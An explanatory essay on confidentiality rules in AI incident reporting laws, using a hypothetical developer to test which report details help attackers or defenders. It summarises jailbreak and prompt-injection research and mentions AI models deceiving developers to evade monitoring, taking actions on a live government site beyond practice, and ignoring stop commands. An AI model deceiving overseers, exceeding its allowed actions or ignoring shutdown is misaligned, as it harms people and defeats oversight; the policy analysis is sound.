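# Confidentiality provisions in mandatory AI incident reporting

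## What an AI incident report contains and who can see it

An AI incident report is a notice to a public authority describing an event in which an AI system caused harm or came close to it. California has required such reports from the developers of the most compute-intensive AI models since January 2026. New York's requirement takes effect in January 2027, and the European Union's AI Act imposes similar duties on a wider range of companies. Airlines, hospitals and nuclear plants have reported accidents to governments for decades. The AI laws also contain confidentiality provisions, which limit who may read a report once the authority has it, because an account of how a system failed can help attackers, reveal business secrets or become evidence against the company that wrote it.

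### Incidents and near misses

Researchers and lawmakers disagree on what an AI incident is. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025), a paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), limits the term to events that led to actual harm: injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly have led to such harm but didn't is called a hazard. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) uses "incident" for both, and calls the second kind a near miss, the usual term in aviation and medicine.

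A definition of "incident" that includes near misses suits a discussion of secrecy better than a narrower one, because often only the company knows about a near miss. A death or a blackout has witnesses, so the press will probably hear of it whatever the law says. Near misses are also far more common than harmful incidents, at least in medicine. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm.

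The statutes use narrower terms than either paper. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually shortened to SB 53, requires reports of a "critical safety incident", which can take four forms:

1. Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numerical parameters that determine its behavior), alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materializes and does harm. The law reserves "catastrophic" for risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or destroying over $1 billion of property, in a single incident.
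3. The developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

Only the fourth form can be a near miss. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes one of Anthropic's models filing visa applications on a live government website when it should have been practicing on a copy. Such an incident is not clearly reportable in California. The EU's term, "serious incident", covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) points out that this definition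 leaves out near misses.

### Who has to report

California's reporting duty applies to frontier developers, which are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act adopts California's definition but allows only 72 hours, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's summary. The law firm Davis Polk explains that a new office inside the state's Department of Financial Services will run the scheme. Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) distinguishes two EU duties. Article 73 of the AI Act applies to providers of "high-risk"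 AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. They must report to national authorities within two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and fifteen days otherwise. Article 55 applies to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", who must report to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). China has a different kind of rule. Wei and Heim note that companies offering generative AI there have had to report "illegal content" to the government since 2023. US federal agencies published voluntary incident guidance in October 2026.

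### What goes into a report

Reporting schemes mostly cover the same six matters: the date, the system, what happened, why, who or what was harmed, and what the company has done about it. They differ considerably in how much detail they require on each. The comparison below draws on the text of SB 53, Sidhu and colleagues' description of the European Commission's draft templates, and the OECD framework, which has 29 fields, seven of them mandatory. For corrective action in the EU, it relies on Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*.

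| Field | SB 53 | European Commission templates | OECD framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Date of the incident | Start, end and detection | First known occurrence (optional) |
| System | Whether the incident involved internal use of a frontier model | Product ID, serial or batch number, software version | Name, version and developer (optional) |
| What happened | A "short and plain statement" | What went wrong | Title, description and supporting material |
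| Cause | No separate field | Likely cause at first, root cause in the final report | The system's role in the incident; details of model and training data (optional) |
| Harm | Reasons the event qualifies as a critical safety incident | Type and severity, with a focus on users | Type and severity; number of people affected (optional) |
| Corrective action | No separate field | Measures to address the incident | Actions taken (optional) |

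California's list is short enough that a developer could probably satisfy it in half a page, without naming a cause or a remedy. The amount of sensitive material in the state's files will therefore depend heavily on how much companies volunteer. The OECD framework covers much more, including an optional field for the steps to reproduce the incident. For some failures, those steps amount to a working method for exploiting the flaw.

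A report's contents also depend on when it is filed. A company that reports within two or three days rarely knows why its system failed. Wei and Heim therefore suggest a brief first notice for severe incidents, followed by details and investigative results, and the Commission's templates work in roughly this way. SB 53 permits an amended report but does not require one. The first notice may contain little worth keeping confidential beyond the fact that an incident occurred. Most of the case for confidentiality applies to later reports, which contain most of the engineering detail.

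### Who might read it

The authority that receives a report sees it first, though not all of its staff can. SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to restrict reports about internal use of frontier models to staff with a specific need to know. The receiving authority may then share a report with other public bodies, which is known as onward sharing. The Office or the state attorney general may send critical safety incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after they "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. CalMatters, a California news outlet, reports that legislators' copies may be redacted where companies claim trade secrets.

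Rival developers could use the information, since their models may share the same weakness. SB 53 gives them no access, but some of them exchange warnings privately. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes a March 2025 agreement under which six members of this industry body (Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. Recipients may use it only for safety and security work. These exchanges are voluntary and separate from reports to government. The Forum wants to keep them separate because it expects companies to share less if sharing could trigger a legal duty to report.

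SB 53 contains no procedure for sending the report to people harmed by the incident. Researchers are in much the same position and rely on public collections such as the AI Incident Database, which accepts submissions from anyone, and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, which gathers cases from the news. Wei and Heim consider such databases a good first step but find that they often lack the information needed for safety learning.

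From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual aggregated report that gives the public counts and patterns across incidents without identifying the companies. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the first report as due on January 1.

### The case for publicity and the case for secrecy

Publicity helps others learn from incidents, since developers cannot guard against failures they don't know about. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which heavily influenced SB 53, treats pooled incident information as a basis for better practice and future regulation. Publicity also supports accountability, because customers, voters and victims can judge a company, or the agency that supervises it, only if they know what happened. Most urgently, publicity warns people who depend on a faulty system, so they can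 stop using it well before an investigation ends.

Security is the most familiar reason for confidentiality. The California Legislature gave it for its own restrictions, saying that publishing the details might endanger people or hamper the response to the incident. Companies also want to protect trade secrets, information that is commercially valuable because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on incidents involving AI agents, warns that fear of exposing intellectual property can lead to under-reporting, and cites the Biological Weapons Convention as a precedent.

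Disclosure could also discourage candor, because an honest report sets out what engineers knew and when, which Hoefer observes is as valuable to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to anyone trying to prevent the next incident. The evidence may also include users' conversations with a chatbot, which raises privacy concerns. Removing users' names is only a partial answer. Sidhu and colleagues cite research showing that attackers can recover sensitive information from supposedly anonymized data. Finally, an agency with an open investigation may not want to tip off an intruder or publish an explanation that turns out to be wrong.

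Some of these reasons are temporary. Much of the security argument no longer applies once the developer has fixed a flaw or the agency has closed its investigation, whereas a trade secret or a lawsuit can last for years. The reasons for publicity can also conflict with each other. Wei and Heim found that few reporting systems in other industries pursue both learning and accountability, because people who expect a fine are reluctant to explain their mistakes.

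### Four protections that people confuse

The word "confidential" can refer to any of four legal rules that protect a report, and a report may be protected by one without the other three.

A public records exemption lets an authority refuse a public request for a document, but does not by itself forbid the authority to release it. SB 53 exempts critical safety incident reports from the California Public Records Act, the law under which people ask to see state documents.

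A duty of secrecy forbids officials to disclose information they received in their work. Article 78 of the EU AI Act imposes such a duty. Because the duty applies to officials, it would not ordinarily stop a company from publishing its own account of what went wrong.

Privilege keeps a document out of court proceedings. The best-known example protects what clients tell their lawyers, and a legislature can create a similar rule for safety reports. Wei and Heim list questions that policymakers should consider clarifying up front, including whether litigants can obtain incident reports.

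A use restriction lets an authority read a report but not use it to punish the party that filed it. For example, American pilots and other aviation workers can report their mistakes to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs because it does not regulate airlines. NASA removes identifying details from the reports, and the Federal Aviation Administration, which does regulate airlines, cannot use them in enforcement except in certain cases. The EU gives AI companies weaker protection. According to act legal, the Commission has made clear that filing a serious incident report is not an admission of wrongdoing. An investigator could still rely on the facts in the report.

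Suppose a large frontier developer called Larkfield supplies the AI model that controls the robots in a California warehouse. One night the model ignores a stop command and a robot breaks a worker's arm. Larkfield classes this as a loss of control causing bodily injury and reports it to the Office of Emergency Services on time. In the report, Larkfield discloses that the model had ignored stop commands in two tests the month before, and that engineers had put off the fix until the next release.

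A newspaper asks the Office for the report, and the Office refuses, as the exemption in SB 53 allows. Then the worker sues Larkfield for negligence. Her lawyer uses discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can demand relevant documents from the other, to ask Larkfield for its own copy of the report and the drafts and emails behind it. Larkfield can't rely on the exemption, because it applies to requests made to public bodies under the Public Records Act, not to discovery from a private company. SB 53 also doesn't make the report privileged, and the California Legislature added that the act does "not limit any rights or remedies under existing law".

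Larkfield could also claim that some passages record legal advice, or ask the judge for a protective order that lets the worker's lawyer read the report but not publish it. The Office might resist giving up its copy, but the lawyer would have little need for it if she got Larkfield's. Unless one of Larkfield's objections succeeds, the lawyer will read the sentence about the two tests, which is probably the most damaging in the report. SB 53 also doesn't restrict how the report can be used, so the attorney general could cite the same sentence in a suit for civil penalties if it showed that Larkfield had broken its own published safety framework.

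## Which details help attackers and which help defenders

The sentence about the two failed tests could make Larkfield lose its lawsuit, but it wouldn't help an attacker, because it doesn't explain how to make a robot ignore a stop command. The security argument for confidentiality covers only details that someone could use to cause harm. Even some of those are worth publishing, because they help other people protect themselves.

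### Swire's model

Peter Swire, a law professor who had worked on computer security in the Clinton White House, started from two conflicting slogans. Programmers say there is no security through obscurity, meaning that a system gets safer when outsiders can inspect it and point out its flaws, while a military slogan from the Second World War warns that "loose lips sink ships". Swire's 2004 paper, summarized in Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, separates two effects of disclosure. Disclosure may help attackers by revealing a weakness they would otherwise have missed, and it may help defenders by teaching them how to fix the weakness or by alerting more of them to it. Combining the two effects gives four cases, which Swire named after the settings where they are typical.

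| | Little help to attackers | Much help to attackers |
|---|---|---|
| **Much help to defenders** | Open source: publish | Information sharing: tell trusted defenders |
| **Little help to defenders** | Public domain: publication changes little | Military: keep secret |

Secrecy helps defenders less when attackers can try many times. Swire (2001), in *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, an early draft of the same ideas, used the example of a pit covered with leaves. The pit may well catch the first trespasser, but it won't catch the next one if the first survives to warn him. Attackers can easily probe a firewall or a copy of a program over and over, and Swire added in a 2004 reply to critics on a security mailing list that they learn from each attempt and talk to each other. Openness suits computer security more often than it suits an army because secrecy about how a program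 works tends not to last.

Swire made exceptions for passwords and the details of surveillance, which he said should stay secret. Unlike a pit, which a trespasser discovers by falling in, a hidden camera can go unnoticed even if he walks past it every night.

Dave Aitel, a security practitioner, thought the idea of a first-time attack was wrong for software, since an attacker can run a program as many times as necessary. In an exchange that Aitel (2004) quoted on the same list, Swire replied that this isn't true of software running on someone else's system. Commercial AI models fall between these two cases. Most run on the developer's computers, but anyone with an account can send many prompts before the developer notices and closes the account.

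Swire also concluded that publication does more good when defenders are numerous, when nobody can reach them privately, and when nobody can order them to act. A handful of frontier AI developers can exchange warnings privately, as members of the Frontier Model Forum already do, but most of the thousands of businesses that build products on their models will hear about a weakness only if someone publishes it.

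### Shevlane and Dafoe on AI research

In 2019 OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-2, a program that generated text, because it feared misuse. Critics argued, as people had in software security, that attackers would build their own version anyway and that defenders needed to study the threat. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) asked whether those arguments hold for AI research and broke Swire's two effects into factors to examine case by case.

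Two factors determine how much a publication helps attackers. The first is what Shevlane and Dafoe call counterfactual possession, or whether the attackers would have obtained the knowledge anyway, by finding it themselves or hearing it from each other. Shevlane and Dafoe reject the popular argument that researchers may as well publish because another group will soon publish the same thing. They think researchers should ask which rule they would want their whole field to follow, since otherwise every group can use the others as an excuse.

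The second factor is whether attackers can understand and apply what they read. Some publications contain everything needed to do harm, while others are useless without further skill or money. Highly skilled attackers can apply almost anything but would probably have discovered it themselves, while beginners can neither discover it nor apply it. Publication therefore most helps attackers of intermediate skill, although ready-made exploit code also helps people with hardly any skill.

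The same two factors apply to defenders, along with three more: how many people will work on a solution once they know of the problem, whether an effective solution exists, and how much it costs to distribute. All three favor defenders when the flaw is in software. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it. Flaws in mechanical locks are much harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to give up master keys.

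Many misuses of AI exploit weaknesses that, like the lock's, are harder to fix than a software flaw. Shevlane and Dafoe describe criminals who imitated a chief executive's voice on the telephone. The criminals exploited people's habit of recognizing each other by voice, which no software update will change. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make security worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing computer security research would.

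That conclusion is probably too pessimistic for incident reports about misuse. A research paper may give attackers an ability that none of them had, but in a misuse incident at least one attacker already has the ability, and other potential victims may not know about it. With a near miss, if Larkfield's own staff found the weakness, attackers could first learn of it from the report.

### A test for a single detail

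The two papers suggest publishing a detail if the harm that informed defenders prevent exceeds the harm that newly informed attackers add. Each amount of harm is a product of four terms.

> Harm averted = defenders reached × share who didn't already know × share of those who can act on it × harm each one averts
>
> Harm added = attackers reached × share who didn't already know × share of those who can use it × harm each one causes

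The second term on each line is counterfactual possession. The third covers skill and, for defenders, whether a solution exists and what it costs to adopt. Estimates of the harm each attacker causes should account for any defenses that the same publication prompts.

Suppose Larkfield also runs a chatbot. A gang gets around its safeguards and uses it to write convincing fake invoices, which several hospitals pay. Larkfield reports this to an authority, which must decide whether to publish the gang's exact prompts along with the rest of the report. All the numbers below are invented.

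| | Report without the prompts | Report with the prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders reached | 200 | 200 |
| Share who didn't already know | 40% | 40% |
| Share of those who can act on it | 25% | 35% |
| Harm each one averts | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| **Harm averted** | **$1.0 million** | **$1.4 million** |
| Attackers reached | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Share who didn't already know | 50% | 50% |
| Share of those who can use it | 1% | 40% |
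| Harm each one causes | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| **Harm added** | **$0.1 million** | **$4.0 million** |

The prompts account for $3.9 million of the $4.0 million in harm that publishing the full report would add, but only $0.4 million of the $1.4 million it would avert. An authority that considers the prompts separately can leave them out and publish the rest, which would avert $1.0 million of harm and add $0.1 million. If it treats the report as a single document, it will withhold everything, because the added harm exceeds the averted harm.

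Whether publishing the prompts does more harm than good depends on how many attackers already have them. If 95% had them before the report came out, publication would add about as much harm ($390,000) as it would avert ($400,000). An authority should therefore check whether a prompt is already circulating online before trying to hide it.

Nobody has real values for most of these terms. Swire didn't try to supply any, and Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) called his model "semi-mathematical" because it only ranks its variables high or low. There is some evidence about attackers from ordinary software, where *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* found that full disclosure of a flaw made attacks come earlier but didn't change their total number. If AI works the same way, publication mainly leaves defenders less time, which matters much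 less once they have a fix. This is roughly why software researchers usually hold back the details until a patch is ready or a deadline passes.

The people estimating the harm also have their own interests. In a later paper, summarized in Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, Swire separates a company's security motive for secrecy from its competitive motive. A company can easily present a competitive motive as a security one. In the 2001 draft, Swire had argued that government agencies, which face no competitors, tend to keep more secret than is good for society. A company and an agency that estimate the harm together may therefore both withhold too much.

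### Sorting one report

The same test can sort every detail in Larkfield's report on the fake invoices. The last row is an extra field that many companies would include.

| Field | Larkfield's entry | Help to attackers | Help to defenders | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | March 3 to 9 | Almost none | Hospitals can check that week's payments | Publish |
| Type of harm | Invoice fraud, $300,000 lost | Almost none | Shows accounts staff what to look for | Publish |
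| Affected sector | Hospitals | Slight, since it suggests a target | Warns other hospitals | Publish |
| Class of weakness | The filter that checks the chatbot's answers missed the invoices | Slight if the label is broad | Other developers can test their own filters | Publish |
| Exact prompts | The full text | High | High for a few developers, low for everyone else | Withhold from the public, share with developers |
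| State of the fix | New filter stops most attempts | High before the fix, lower afterward | Customers can decide whether to keep using the chatbot | Publish once the fix is in place |
| How Larkfield noticed | The warning signs that its monitoring picked up | High | Useful mainly to other developers | Withhold from the public, share with developers |

The hospitals get nearly everything they need from the first three rows. They can't repair the chatbot, and they can recheck a week's invoices without knowing how it failed. Those rows are also the least useful to attackers.

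The class of weakness is harder to judge because who benefits depends on how precisely Larkfield describes it. Other developers would learn nothing from "a safeguard failed", but a competent attacker might be able to reconstruct the prompts from a full paragraph on the kinds of wording that the filter missed. Naming the failed component is a reasonable compromise. Like Swire's hidden camera, Larkfield's method of noticing the gang works better if it stays secret, since attackers who learn what the monitoring looks for will avoid it.

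Whether the filter has been fixed can change from week to week. Announcing that it is still broken would invite attacks, but saying nothing leaves customers using a product they might prefer to switch off. If the fix will take months, the authority could tell customers to stop using the chatbot for a particular purpose without explaining why.

Researchers have already divided real attack data this way. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 contestants attacked 13 AI models through instructions hidden in material such as emails and web pages. They made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. The organizers published each model's failure rate, broad categories of attack and the kinds of task where models were weakest. The published results show, for example, that agents using software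 tools failed almost twice as often as coding agents (4.8% of attempts against 2.5%). The organizers publicly released only 95 of the successful attacks, about 1%, all against Alibaba's Qwen model, after checking that none worked on the closed models in the study. They gave each participating company the attacks on its own models, and gave everything to the British and American government institutes that test AI.

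### When the lesson needs the exploit

Sometimes removing the dangerous fields from a report also removes the lesson. This was true of the master key. Anyone who understood the flaw could make the key, so no summary of it was harmless. Some AI weaknesses may be equally simple. If an ordinary user could reproduce a weakness from the name of its class alone, that name is itself an exploit and belongs in the same row as the prompts.

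Other developers may need the prompts too. A rival that reads about a filter failure knows what to test, but the quickest way to find out whether its own filter would also fail is to run the same prompts. Larkfield can send them privately, but some of those who could use them, such as a small company running its own model, may not be on anyone's list of trusted recipients.

Checking a company's account is the most awkward case. Larkfield claims that its new filter stops most attempts. Without the original prompts, an independent researcher can't test that claim directly and must either trust Larkfield or invent new attacks. An authority with technical staff could run the test itself and publish the result, which would preserve most of the accountability without releasing the prompts.

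### Weaknesses without a complete fix

In ordinary software, the exact details of a flaw are mostly harmless once it has been patched, but AI developers can rarely offer such a patch. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported in December 2025 that it had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer requests it should refuse, and a universal one works across many different requests. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the answers testers obtained were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards.

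Partial fixes can make a large difference. Of the attacks that Dziemian and colleagues collected, 16% worked against Google's Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 45% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro was added to the study after the attacks were collected, so people trying specifically to break it might succeed more often. Larkfield's "stops most attempts" is therefore a realistic entry for the state of the fix, and an authority that waited for a complete fix might never publish anything.

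AISI also measured how much work an attacker can save by using a weakness that is already public. It tested two leading systems, released six months apart, with requests for help with biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness in the first system, but had to develop a new one for the second, which took more than seven hours. The second system also had stronger safeguards, so publicity explains only part of the difference. Publishing the second jailbreak would still save other attackers hours of expert work, and AISI expects that a novice would need far longer to develop one.

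In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The more attackers can automate their searches, the less any single published prompt adds to what they could find themselves. Automation therefore weakens the case for keeping individual prompts secret, but strengthens it for the automated method.

### Weaknesses that carry over to rival models

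Publishing a flaw in one company's AI model can endanger its competitors' models too, which isn't usually true of other software. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment (2025)*, a study by the security company Gray Swan AI and AISI, collected 1.8 million attack attempts against 22 models and found that successful attacks often worked on other models, especially those from the same developer. This raises the possibility of many systems failing together. *SoK (2026)*, a survey of jailbreaks, constructed attacks on one model and tried them on others. The most transferable method succeeded about 43% of the time on average.

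How well an attack transfers depends greatly on which model it first beat. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran, attacks that had beaten the most robust model, Claude Opus 4.5, worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. Attacks that had beaten Qwen never worked on Claude Opus 4.5. The first group contains only 44 attacks, and contestants could adapt a trick from one model to another, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. But the gap is wide, and the 2025 study found the same pattern.

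A report about the best-defended model may therefore contain the most dangerous prompts, because they are likely to work on weaker models too. Rival developers would also benefit most from seeing these prompts. Since disclosure would greatly help both attackers and defenders, the prompts fall under Swire's information-sharing case, and the authority should send them to other developers but keep them from the public.

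However, a jailbreak that works on one model is far from certain to work on another. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, gave the same kind of safety training to 150 small models and tried 3,212 jailbreak prompts on each. They then measured how closely the successful prompts matched between any two models, using a correlation in which 1 would mean a perfect match.

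| What the two models had in common | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The same base model, given safety training twice | 0.984 |
| The same training data, but separate training runs | 0.811 |
| Neither the data nor the training run | 0.779 |

Even models from separate training runs on different data mostly failed on the same prompts. The prompts that most often broke one model broke the other only about 8% less often. But the best of 91 attack templates remained the best in only 27% of pairs after a new training run on the same data. A rival developer can therefore expect Larkfield's prompts to be relevant, but has to test them to find out which will do the most damage. Commercial models are much larger than these and differ in their safety training, so their weaknesses are probably less alike than the table suggests.

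### Copies that nobody can recall

Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can download and run them. When such a model has a weakness, the developer can release a better version but can't replace the copies people already have. AISI points out that anyone with a copy can also remove its trained-in refusals cheaply and switch off any separate monitoring.

Jailbreaks for open-weight models generally don't need strict secrecy, even though nobody can patch every copy. A criminal who can strip the refusals from his own copy has little use for a prompt that gets around them, so publishing the prompt adds little harm.

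Publishing an attack on an open-weight model may give an outsider a new way to attack someone else's copy, whose safeguards he can't remove. A hospital that uses such a model to read its incoming email, for example, stays exposed until it changes models or adds its own protection. The 95 attacks that Dziemian and colleagues released are of this type. Their choice of which attacks to release protected the closed models, whose developers can update them centrally, but left companies running Qwen to protect their own copies.

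## State laws in California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services withhold an entire incident report from public requests, including the harmless parts. Finer tests apply only when officials pass a report on or summarize it. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, says the state trusts developers to manage the risks of their models and disclose the evidence, while public bodies verify their claims. The confidentiality rules determine who else can verify those claims.

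### One report's path through SB 53

California gives developers 15 days to report after "discovering the critical safety incident" but doesn't define discovery. Suppose the robot in Larkfield's warehouse broke the worker's arm on June 1, 2027, and Larkfield's engineers determined on June 4 that the model had ignored the stop command. Larkfield would have until June 16 if the 15 days ran from the injury, or until June 19 if they ran from the engineers' finding.

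If the same model is still running robots elsewhere and could seriously hurt someone else at any moment, Larkfield has only 24 hours to report. It can report to an authority other than the Office of Emergency Services, which for a warehouse would more likely be the police or the state's workplace safety regulator. The act makes the 15-day rule "subject to" the 24-hour rule but doesn't specify whether the urgent notice replaces the ordinary report, so a cautious developer would file both.

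SB 53's public records exemption covers incident reports submitted to the Office, but its wording does not cover an urgent notice to the police. To withhold such a notice, the police would have to rely on a different part of the Public Records Act, such as its protection for investigative files.

Larkfield files through an online portal. On its page for the portal, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, the Office (Cal OES) invites developers and members of the public to "confidentially submit" their reports. The statute uses the word "confidentially" only for a different document, the summary of risks from a developer's internal use of its models. The confidentiality of incident reports therefore depends on the exemption and on how the Office chooses to handle them.

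The form has the four fields that SB 53 requires. Larkfield could fill them in like this:

| Field | Larkfield's entry |
|---|---|
| Date of the incident | June 1, 2027 |
| Why it qualifies | Loss of control of a frontier model, causing bodily injury |
| Short and plain statement | A model controlling warehouse robots did not obey a stop command, and a robot injured a worker |
| Internal use of a frontier model? | No |

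An attacker would learn almost nothing from these entries, and the worker's lawyer wouldn't learn much more. The form didn't ask for the damaging sentence about the two earlier tests. A developer that takes legal advice will probably leave such sentences out, because SB 53 doesn't require them or protect a company that volunteers them.

Failing to report at all is riskier, at least for large frontier developers, which face a civil penalty of up to $1 million. These are frontier developers whose annual revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million. The penalty clause doesn't mention smaller frontier developers, although they have the same duty to report.

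The Office must review every report from a developer and may review those from the public. SB 53 doesn't describe what a review involves. It gives the Office no express power to demand logs or interview engineers, and it doesn't require the Office to tell the developer what it concluded.

The Office or the attorney general may, but need not, send the report to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. SB 53 sets no conditions on sharing, such as requiring recipients to keep the report secret. The California Legislature has its own open-records law, separate from the Public Records Act, and federal agencies are subject to the federal Freedom of Information Act. A newspaper that fails to get the report from the Office could therefore request it under different rules from another body that has a copy.

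The last step is an annual report containing "anonymized and aggregated information" about the incidents the Office has reviewed. Larkfield's accident would appear in the report due on January 1, 2028, seven months after the event, perhaps as one loss of control with one injury. Readers might still guess the company, since few companies qualify as frontier developers. The act requires the Office to send the report to the Legislature and the governor but doesn't separately require it to publish anything. The public will probably still be able to read the report, because California's online register of agency reports has a space for a link to each one.

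### The tests for withholding

SB 53 repeatedly names the same four interests: "trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity of a frontier developer, or national security". Their weight depends on what someone wants to do with the information.

| Situation | Who decides | Test |
|---|---|---|
| A member of the public requests a report | The Office | No test, because the exemption covers every report |
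| Officials send a report to another public body | The Office or the attorney general | They must "strongly consider any risks" to the four interests |
| The Office writes its annual report on incidents | The Office | It must leave out information that "would compromise" any of the four, or that another law prohibits |
| The attorney general writes an annual report on employees' disclosures | The attorney general | The same, with "confidentiality of a covered employee" as a fifth interest |
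| A developer publishes its own safety documents | The developer | It may redact what is "necessary to protect" the four interests, or to comply with another law |

The test for onward sharing is weak, because an official can strongly consider the risk to Larkfield's trade secrets and still send the report. In the annual reports, officials must leave out any detail they decide would do damage. "Would compromise" is fairly demanding, since it seems to require more than a possibility of harm, but the act doesn't specify how sure officials have to be or whether they may weigh the harm against the value of a warning.

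None of this matters for an ordinary request from the public. Larkfield's four entries would probably pass every test in the table, and the Office could still refuse to release them. Many other exemptions in the Public Records Act require an agency to black out the sensitive passages and release the rest, but when the law exempts a whole document, the agency doesn't have to release any of it. Applied to the invoice fraud, the same rule would keep the dates, the type of fraud and the affected sector from the hospitals to protect a few lines of prompts.

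Officials who followed the wording strictly could leave an incident out of the annual report if the company persuaded them that the description gave away a trade secret. The list does not include embarrassment or exposure to lawsuits, so they could not leave an incident out on those grounds.

### Risk summaries and employees' reports

Incident reports share the exemption with two other kinds of document, which travel by different routes.

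Summaries of risk from internal use cover models that a developer runs for its own purposes, including unreleased ones. A large frontier developer must explain in its published safety framework how it assesses whether such use could lead to catastrophe, for example if a model got around the company's oversight. It sends the Office a summary of any assessment every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it sets. The Office must limit access to "only personnel with a specific need to know the information" and protect the files from intruders.

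The need-to-know rule applies to "any reports related to internal use of frontier models". That wording is broad enough to include an incident report if the developer answered yes to the fourth question on the form, so that answer may determine how many officials can read the report. If Larkfield's model had escaped its controls while writing code for Larkfield's own engineers, the Office would probably have had to keep the report from most of its staff.

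SB 53 does not expressly allow the Office to pass on the summaries. Its clause on onward sharing covers only incident reports and employees' reports. The summaries are also not included in any annual report, so lawmakers and the public could go years without seeing even totals from them. The more natural reading of the act is that the California Legislature meant the Office to share only the documents it listed, although a lawyer for the Office could argue that the act's silence leaves it free to share the summaries too. Their omission is unfortunate because they can describe a danger before anyone gets hurt.

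SB 53 protects reports by "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable colleague that the company has broken the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. The list of recipients does not include newspapers or the public.

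A broken arm is far below the act's threshold for catastrophe, so a Larkfield safety engineer who knew about the failed tests would do better to report a violation, such as Larkfield ignoring its own safety framework or failing to report the accident. Other California whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place, might also protect her.

California's SB 53 protects employees' identities unevenly. The attorney general must keep details that would expose employees out of the annual report, but employee confidentiality is not among the interests officials must consider before sending a report to the Legislature or the governor. The attorney general's whistleblower hotline partly fills this gap. An older law requires the attorney general to keep the caller's identity and employer confidential during the initial review (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025).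 SB 53 allows employees to use the hotline, and those worried about being named would be wise to do so.

### Documents that developers publish themselves

SB 53 also requires companies to publish some information directly. A large frontier developer must post its safety framework, and every frontier developer must post a transparency report when it releases a new model. Large developers must include summaries of their risk assessments in that report.

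The developer does its own redaction. If Larkfield redacted a paragraph on how it detects misuse, it would have to "describe the character and justification of the redaction" as far as security allowed. It might say that it had removed details of its monitoring for cybersecurity reasons, so readers would know that something was missing and what kind of information it was. Larkfield would also have to keep the full text for five years.

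SB 53 doesn't require California's Office of Emergency Services to announce that it has received an incident report or to describe what it is withholding. Companies, by contrast, must describe and justify redactions in the safety documents they publish under the act. The Office could meet the same standard by publishing a short note for each report that gives the reason for secrecy in a sentence.

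The redaction rule covers only documents that developers must publish, so it does not entitle Larkfield to redact what it sends to the Office. Larkfield would rarely want to, because the form is so short.

### What the exemption leaves open

SB 53 doesn't say whether the Office may release a report voluntarily. It probably may, since an exemption permits secrecy without requiring it and SB 53 adds no general duty of secrecy. The need-to-know rule would restrict the release of anything related to internal use. For other reports, the main obstacle would be a separate law, such as trade secret law. California courts allow a company to sue to block a release that the law prohibits, but Larkfield couldn't sue on the basis of the exemption alone, because the exemption doesn't prohibit release.

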